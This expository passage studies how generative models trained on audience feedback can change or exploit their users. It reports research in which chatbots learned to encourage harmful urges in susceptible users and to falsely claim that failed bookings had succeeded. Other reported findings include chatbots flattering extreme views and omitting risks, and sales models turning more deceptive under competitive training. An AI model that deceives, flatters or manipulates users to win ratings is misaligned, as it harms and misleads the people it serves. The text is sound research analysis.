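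In three settings, a chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. When users described a harmful urge, such as gambling or stealing, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it, the chatbot learned to encourage such urges. When a booking tool always failed but users couldn't see the failure, it claimed that the bookings had gone through. When users asked political questions that revealed their own views, it agreed with extreme opinions. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

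In these three settings, the chatbot exploited rating rules that did not change. Each round brought in users who applied the same rule as before, so what the chatbot wrote in one round could not affect the ratings in the next.

A fourth setting more closely resembles an audience that changes. Users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and the chatbot's answer affected whether they did. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Training scored each conversation by its average rating, so it credited the first answer with the ratings that followed. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead.

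This has the structure of user tampering, because the first reply changes the user, who then gives a higher reward. But the reply changes the user's situation, not their taste in replies. The researchers also built both the influence and the good experience into the setup, which they call unrealistic.

The chatbot could learn to exploit users even when very few of them rewarded it for doing so. In one version of the first setting, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful urges. It learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else proper advice. This chatbot tailored its replies to the user. In the earlier curation loop, where everyone shared the same output, a 2% minority would lose its favourite style unless users chose among more than 50 drafts.

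The chatbot also needed very little information to tell susceptible users from others. In a test with equal numbers of each, their profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to use that. When the profiles gave no clue, it could use only the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. An average over all users can therefore hide a large effect on a few of them.

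Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the chatbot over as many as ten steps of conversation, which should have strengthened the incentive to change users. Harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what a better method would learn.

### Competing for a fixed audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news articles, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different personality, chose the one they preferred. The team then trained the model to imitate the majority's choice.

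This setup is one round of the curation loop with two drafts. If the majority ranked all messages consistently and the new version copied the majority's choices exactly, the new version would beat the old one two-thirds of the time. In the experiment, the version trained by imitation won between 50.1% and 56.3% of comparisons. As in the image experiments with drifting taste, training moved more slowly than the equations predict.

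A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o, then checked the output for false or misleading statements:

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | False or misleading output before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
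| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The increases in false output are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, an additional three or so posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation fell, even though its posts became more popular.

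The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With imitation alone, Llama's sales rose by 6.3 points and its misleading pitches by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came with text feedback.

The simulated people kept the same personalities throughout and had no memory of earlier messages, so they couldn't acquire new tastes or learn to distrust a seller. The models were exploiting fixed responses. In one example, a trained model described a phone-watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the original product description. If the claim was false, a real buyer might notice when the case arrived and ignore the seller's next pitch. Testing on a fixed audience can therefore exaggerate how long deception keeps working, as well as hide changes in taste.

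El and Zou also tested one of the models on people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. This is good evidence that a model trained on a simulated audience can appeal to people's existing preferences. Because each choice measured only an immediate preference, the test can't show whether the descriptions changed what anyone would want later.

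### Two deployed generators

Meta's advertising model, AdLlama, provides evidence from a much larger audience. The click-through rate rose from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% for advertisers who used it, the 6.7% relative gain reported earlier. The standard error in Jiang and colleagues' paper gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for that gain, so the true effect could be very small or twice the estimate.

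The experiment ran for ten weeks, but its design couldn't show whether viewers changed. Meta randomly assigned advertisers to the two models, so the same Facebook user could see ads from both groups. If AdLlama's ads had given people a lasting taste for a certain style, that taste would also have affected how they responded to the other group's ads, and the comparison between advertisers would have missed at least part of the change.

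AdLlama's training also had no feedback loop. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a single round on past data, so no click used in training could reflect exposure to AdLlama's own ads. This resembles rewarding a generator according to its audience's earlier tastes. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of generated ads back into later rounds, which would help the model follow new trends and might let it discover some. Any change the model caused in viewers could then affect its training.

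Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their ads than those without it, though no more ads overall. The experiment didn't test their judgement of a fixed set of ads, so they may just have liked AdLlama's suggestions better, without any change in their tastes.

The flattering version of GPT-4o reached far more people, but OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April 2025, three days after releasing it. User ratings were only part of the cause. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI says that the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and that changes which had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable A/B tests described earlier.

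In its first account, OpenAI said that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which could mean that people tire of flattery or that they come to expect it. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it could have tested this by comparing how heavy and light users rated the older model before the update and after the older model returned. If flattery had changed what people wanted, heavy users' ratings should have fallen more. But users had the update for only three days, so finding no difference would prove little about a model that people use for years.

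### Opinion, writing habit and taste

A generator might change what people believe, how they write or what they like to read, and one of these can change without the others. A campaign statement might persuade someone to vote differently without affecting which novels they enjoy. People who have picked up a chatbot's phrases may not enjoy reading them.

A single answer can change what a person believes. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. The evaluators still wanted correct answers, so their standard of judgement may not have changed, and the models exploited the limits of what evaluators could check.

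Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's help alters people's text. To show that it also changes their writing habits, researchers would have to ask the same people to write without the model some weeks later and see whether the alterations remained.

Measuring changes in taste requires another kind of test, in which people judge the same content while their exposure varies. The psychology experiments behind the equations for drifting taste do this, but their exposures were too brief for us to estimate the exposure rate $\rho$ for someone who reads a generator's stories every evening for a year.

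### Measuring how much a firm can change people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a single measure of how far a firm can change its users. For each user $u$, let $z(u)$ be some recorded data under the current system, and let $z_f(u)$ be what the data would be if the firm took action $f$, such as deploying a new model. The firm's performative power is

$$P = \sup_{f}\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\right],$$

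which is the largest average change the firm could cause with any action open to it. An experiment with one action gives a lower bound. For example, if a new version of a story generator changes each reader's time on horror by 12 minutes a week on average, the site's power over horror reading is at least 12 minutes. Nobody needs to know the firm's objective, or why readers responded.

Hardt and colleagues apply the measure to an existing study of search advertising. Moving an ad from second position to first raised clicks by 0.0048 per showing, or 21% of the average rate in second position. They conclude that the search firm has substantial power over what people click on.

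That power doesn't imply lasting change. If the firm moves the ad back, its clicks should fall again, because people's interests needn't have changed. The choice of $z$ should therefore depend on the kind of power being measured. For power over taste, $z$ should be a reader's ratings of a fixed set of stories. For power over opinions, it should be answers to a fixed survey, and for power over writing habits, it should be text that people produce without help.

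The average can also hide the targeted effects that Williams and colleagues found. If a generator moves 2% of readers by half the length of a taste scale and doesn't move anyone else, the average change is only 1% of the scale. A regulator who looked only at $P$ might miss the large effect on those readers.

Hardt and colleagues also link the measure to the difference between retraining and steering. They prove that a firm that fits past data does nearly as well as one that accounts for its own influence:

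$$\text{PR}(\theta_{\text{fit}}) \le \text{PR}(\theta_O) + 4L_zP,$$

where $L_z$ is again the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. A firm with little power therefore has little to gain from steering. The reverse doesn't follow. On the style dial with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $c=0.1$, the generator could move taste by at most 0.35 from its native value of 0.3. The bound allows a gain of 1.33 from steering, but the actual gain is 0.005.

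In the paper's theoretical model, people spend effort or money changing themselves to obtain a favourable decision from a classifier. A firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, and less when people have good alternatives. Readers don't choose their tastes in this way, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

### Estimating feedback from two rounds of retraining

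A developer can also try to estimate its influence from the models it has already trained. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt's update adds the same stable signal in every round. Subtracting one round's update from the next removes it:

$$f_{t+2}-f_{t+1} = \frac{b}{1+\delta}\,(f_{t+1}-f_t).$$

The ratio of two successive changes, multiplied by $1+\delta$, is therefore the feedback strength $b$. For a predictor that scores many pieces of content, the formula combines them:

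$$b = (1+\delta)\,\frac{\langle f_{t+2}-f_{t+1},\;f_{t+1}-f_t\rangle}{\lVert f_{t+1}-f_t\rVert^2}.$$

For example, suppose there is no penalty ($\delta=0$) and a predictor's score for horror goes from 0.20 to 0.50 and then 0.62. The changes are 0.30 and 0.12, so $b=0.12/0.30=0.4$. The stable part of the response is $0.50-0.4\times0.20=0.42$. The developer can then predict that the score will settle at $0.42/(1-0.4)=0.70$.

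The calculation fails if taste also changes for other reasons. If a popular horror film adds 0.06 to the stable part between the two rounds, the second change is 0.18 instead of 0.12, and the estimate of $b$ rises to 0.6. The developer would then predict a final score of 0.95, when the true one is 0.80. A steady trend causes a larger error. If a genre's popularity rises by the same amount every round and the model has no influence, successive changes are equal and the formula gives $b=1$, the value associated with lock-in.

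Sampling error, by contrast, makes the estimate of $b$ too low. Once retraining has settled, the remaining changes come mostly from the limited number of responses in each round. An unusually high score tends to drop back in the next round, so successive changes tend to have opposite signs. If the true $b$ is 0.4, the formula gives about −0.3 across many pieces of content, which would wrongly suggest that readers were turning away from what the model favoured.

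Running two versions at once avoids the problem with trends. Suppose one version starts with a horror score of 0.20 and another with 0.70, and the developer retrains each on its own randomly assigned readers. Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything that affects both groups equally. In the horror film example, the scores go to 0.50 and 0.70, then to 0.68 and 0.76. The gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.20 to 0.08, which gives the correct $b=0.4$ in both rounds.

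In Hardt's model, $b$ measures how strongly people respond to the version currently in use. They may respond because it has changed what they like or only because it shows them some content more often, so even a perfect estimate of $b$ would not show whether their tastes had changed.

### Learning from readers the model has changed

A developer might study these effects on a small group before releasing a generator to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines when the results of such a pilot generalise to a wider population. In its main example, job centres in Bavaria use a model to predict who will stay unemployed long-term, and offer training to people at high risk. The training helps some of them find work, so the model's predictions change the outcomes the next model learns from. The employment service wants to know how well that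 model will work in the rest of Germany.

Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how wrong the model could be. In the worst case, people in the pilot respond in ways that make its predictions look accurate, while the wider population's response makes them false. The limits depend on the size of the pilot and on the share of its members who changed their behaviour. Using German employment records from 1975 to 2017, the team shows that the limits loosen as the service assigns more people to training, because people it has changed are a less reliable guide to others.

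The same conflict would arise on the style dial. Suppose a pilot moves its readers' taste from 0.3 to 0.4 and the developer fits the generator to them. New readers, whose taste is still 0.3, would find the stories too intense, even though the match measured in the pilot was perfect. If the developer attributes this to poor fit and retrains on the new readers while their taste is also changing, it may never learn what either group originally wanted.

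The limits describe worst cases and assume that people's responses change gradually as the model changes. A developer can learn from them that a pilot's results may not transfer, but not whether a reader's taste has changed.

### A holdout experiment

To tell whether a generator is tracking readers' tastes or changing them, an experiment has to keep some readers away from it. A story site could randomly assign new readers to three groups before they read anything. The first group would use a generator that starts out writing mostly tragedies, and the second would use one that starts out writing mostly comedies. The site would retrain each generator on its own group's responses. The third group, the holdout, would read archived stories that predate the generators.

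At the start and every few months after that, everyone would compare the same pairs of stories by human authors. The pairs should include styles that the generators have stopped writing, and the site should never train on the answers. It should also test people who have quit. Otherwise, if readers who dislike tragedies leave, it could look as if readers had come to like tragedies more. Kanwal and Tran's review suggests that the test may influence what people prefer, but it would do so in all three groups.

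The two starting points help to separate outcomes that would look the same with only one generator:

| Where the two generators end | How their readers' taste ends | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| close together | like the holdout's | tracking |
| far apart | far apart, each closer to its own generator | lock-in |
| close together | similar in both groups, but unlike the holdout's | a common push on taste, possibly steering |

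Retraining can produce the pattern in the last row without any reward for later responses, as in the coin-flip example, where exposure amplified an existing leaning. To test for steering, the site would need to train another pair of generators, crediting each story only with the immediate response to it. If their readers' taste stayed close to the holdout's, the reward for later responses would be the likely cause of the pattern. Staff would also have to avoid choosing versions by long-term retention, because that could restore the incentive to steer.

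After six months or a year, the site could give everyone archive stories for a while and repeat the test. If the difference between the groups disappeared, that would suggest a temporary effect, and how fast it faded would help estimate $\kappa$, the pull back to native taste. If clicks rose while the groups' test results stayed the same, the generator would have become better at appealing to existing taste, or at exploiting it.

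The experiment would need many readers, because a small change in their choices can decide the outcome. In the earlier two-style example with $\rho=0.02$, readers begin by choosing style A 52.5% of the time. By round ten, A's share of the output has peaked and style B is about to take over permanently, but readers still choose A 49.9% of the time. The site would need about 5,800 readers per group, each judging one pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If native taste and strong exposure had left readers choosing A only 42% of the time, about 350 per group would be enough.

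Targeted effects are harder to find. If 2% of readers became 50 percentage points less likely to choose A and nobody else changed, the average probability of choosing A would fall by one percentage point. Detecting that would take about 39,000 readers in each group. Asking each person to judge many pairs would reduce the number of readers needed and help to identify the few who had changed.

A holdout on one site also misses influence that reaches people in other ways. Hardt and colleagues point out that several firms can have a great deal of power together even if each has little. If most sites build their generators on the same underlying model, readers in the holdout group will see that model's style on other sites, and the difference between the groups will understate the model's effect. Assigning whole towns or language communities instead of individuals would capture more of this shared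 influence. But there are far fewer towns than readers, so only a large effect would be distinguishable from the ordinary differences between towns.
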